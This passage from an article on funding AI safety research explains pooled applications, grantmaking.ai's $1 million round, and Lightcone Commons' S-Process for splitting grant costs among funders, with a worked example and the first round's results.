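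One commenter on Chen's questions thought a crash might matter less than it seems, because money for AI safety would be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled. That is a reasonable point about research meant to beat a deadline, but it applies less well to the researchers, who would lose their jobs together and might not return when progress resumed. It also assumes that the crash is caused by a slowdown in AI. Chen suggested that a government might shut down Anthropic in favour of a competitor. Much of the new money for safety could then disappear while AI kept advancing.

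When Coefficient Giving invests in AI companies for charitable reasons, it and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation donate the shares by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they don't profit from AI policies that Coefficient's grantees promote. This removes a conflict of interest but does little to reduce the exposure of the fortune behind most of its grants.

### Sharing forms and information

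The most complete way to end fragmentation is for funders to pool everything in a single call. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did this with its partners in the Alignment Project, so each of the roughly 800 applicants went through one application process. If six of the partners had run separate calls and everyone had applied to all of them, there would have been 4,800 applications. The drawback is that a rejected applicant loses the chance of support from every partner at once.

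Funders can share a common application and still make their own decisions. Lightcone Commons' *Apply* asks applicants what they are working on, what they would do with the money, and who is involved, along with practical details. Applicants can edit their answers after submitting them, and by default every funder and evaluator on the platform can see them. A funder with a particular focus can use the same form. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* takes applications for a fund that the nonprofit Ought sponsors, and each application also enters the main round.

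The website grantmaking.ai goes further by making much of the information public. Its founders wanted a database of every project in the field that needs money, with each project's current needs and the opinions of people who know it. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a project has all the money it needs or will run out next month. Someone with $500,000 to give could use the database to find work that several experts liked and nobody had fully funded.

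To get people to use it, the team opened a $1 million round in the summer of 2026, funded by the donor Anton Makiievskyi and distributed by Manifund. Grants ranged from $5,000 to $50,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*, so the researcher could have covered at most five months of the planned year. The announcement, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, says the team also set aside $100,000 for the people who wrote the most useful comments to give away as they chose. This is an unusual way to find new grantmakers because it tests their judgement in public before they are given money to distribute.

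The round funded 33 of 581 applications, or under 6%, with an average grant of about $30,300. At $60 an hour, the $1 million total pays for about 16,700 hours of research. Applicants would have spent more time applying than the round funded only if they had averaged more than about 29 hours each. With a short form, they probably spent far less.

Reviewers screened out 143 applications and endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects received nothing from the round. The database should help those projects most, because later donors can find them along with the reviewers' opinions. Lightcone Commons imported applications from the site, which gave some of them a second chance. Nobody has published how many of the 58 later found money. The team had hoped to give away about $1 million a month if the first round went well, but by November it had not announced a second round.

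### How the S-Process divides the bill

Lightcone Commons tries to solve the waiting game with a procedure called the S-Process (the S stands for simulation). The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) used it that year with six recommenders and two funders, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology. The Lightcone Commons version has five steps.

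1. Staff read each application as it arrives, give it star ratings and attach a score from software that estimates whether AI wrote the text.
2. Each evaluator writes a funding order, the sequence in which they would spend money if they were the only funder. It might give the first $50,000 to one project, the next $100,000 to another, then return to the first. They can skip projects outside their expertise.
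3. Each funder writes an order too, and can put evaluators in it as well as projects.
4. The software works through these orders. When several funders want the same evaluator, or several evaluators want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets.
5. Everyone sees the result and can revise. Once all the funders approve, they have two months to send the money, and Lightcone bars anyone who doesn't from later rounds.

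Suppose Funder A has $10 million and Funder B has $5 million. Both trust an evaluator named Alice with up to $6 million. They split this two to one, so A gives her $4 million and B gives her $2 million. A prefers Bob for the rest of its money, and B prefers Carol.

Alice would give the deception researcher the full $120,000. Bob would give up to $60,000, and Carol nothing. Alice and Bob have equal budgets, so they split the first $60,000 evenly, and Alice pays the remaining $60,000 alone.

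| Evaluator | From Funder A | From Funder B | Total budget | Paid to the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | $4 million | $2 million | $6 million | $90,000 |
| Bob | $6 million | $0 | $6 million | $30,000 |
| Carol | $0 | $3 million | $3 million | $0 |

A third of Alice's money came from B, so B pays $30,000 of the researcher's grant. A pays the other $90,000, with $60,000 going through Alice and $30,000 through Bob. Neither funder had to guess what the other would do. If A left the round, the software would recalculate. Alice would have only B's $5 million, and the researcher would still receive $120,000 as long as the grant fell within Alice's first $5 million of choices.

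Lightcone charges 3% for the platform and 2% for the evaluators on top of each grant, with lower fees for funders who move large sums. At full rates, the $120,000 grant costs the two funders $126,000.

The rules also limit the grant to the highest amount any one evaluator would give. In the example, Alice's $120,000 and Bob's $60,000 produce a grant of $120,000. If six evaluators each thought the project was worth at most $40,000, they would split the cost of a $40,000 grant, which would fund only four months of a year's work. In practice, the applicant needs at least one evaluator who wants to pay for the whole project.

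One enthusiast is also enough to get a project funded, because Lightcone gives nobody a way to block another funder's grant. In the comparison of six funders, this is closest to the rule that any one of them can fund a project. It suits unusual research but offers little protection against a harmful project with one persuasive supporter. Evaluators can warn each other in comments, and a funder who agrees with a warning can move money away from the evaluator making the mistake.

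Funders could still leave costs to each other by misstating their preferences. If Bob left the researcher off his list because he expected Alice to pay, he would save $30,000 for projects that only he liked. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, concedes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people can game the system a little, but thinks they can't do it without being obvious. That seems right for 15 evaluators who can normally see each other's rankings. Gaming will be harder to notice if the platform attracts dozens of funders, especially since evaluators may use pseudonyms.

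Another difficulty is that evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders direct through them, so their income depends on persuading funders. At full rates, they would earn $900,000 from a $45 million round, an average of $60,000 each. The actual amount is lower because of discounts and because Lightcone waived its fees for the Long-Term Future Fund. An evaluator whose choices turn out well years later earns nothing extra unless funders notice and come back.

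Funders that share a platform are also limited by gaps in its operators' knowledge. Habryka warned in *Lightcone Commons* that sending money to India or Russia was close to impossible in his experience. An Indian applicant replied that his country's restrictions on foreign donations don't cover payment for services, and suggested a research contract instead of a grant. Habryka agreed to look into it. If funders made their own payments, one of them might already have been using such contracts, whereas every funder that relies on Lightcone to send its payments depends on whether Lightcone can use them.

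### The first round

Habryka planned for the platform to grant $15 million to $25 million. By November 1 it expected to grant about $45 million, and the prediction-market company Manifold Markets had announced that several funders had together awarded it $275,000. The system was meant to produce collective grants like this one, though Manifold doesn't do AI safety research.

The larger total is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much money the platform added to the field. Tallinn and Moskovitz accounted for about $15 million of the roughly $24 million on the launch list, and both could have given through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But Tallinn made his $10 million conditional on others providing another $10 million, which gave smaller donors a good reason to join instead of waiting. The best measure of success would be the amount from people who had not given to AI safety before.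 By November the platform's site no longer mentioned two anonymous donors who had been expected to bring at least $5 million between them.

When the platform launched, a commenter calculated that applicants would wait two to five months for a decision. Habryka replied that the long wait applied only to the first round and that he wanted to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, with decisions in two to three weeks. In the meantime, donors can give budgets to people who make fast grants on their own, though few of these were available in the first round. The second round is due to close in mid-December.
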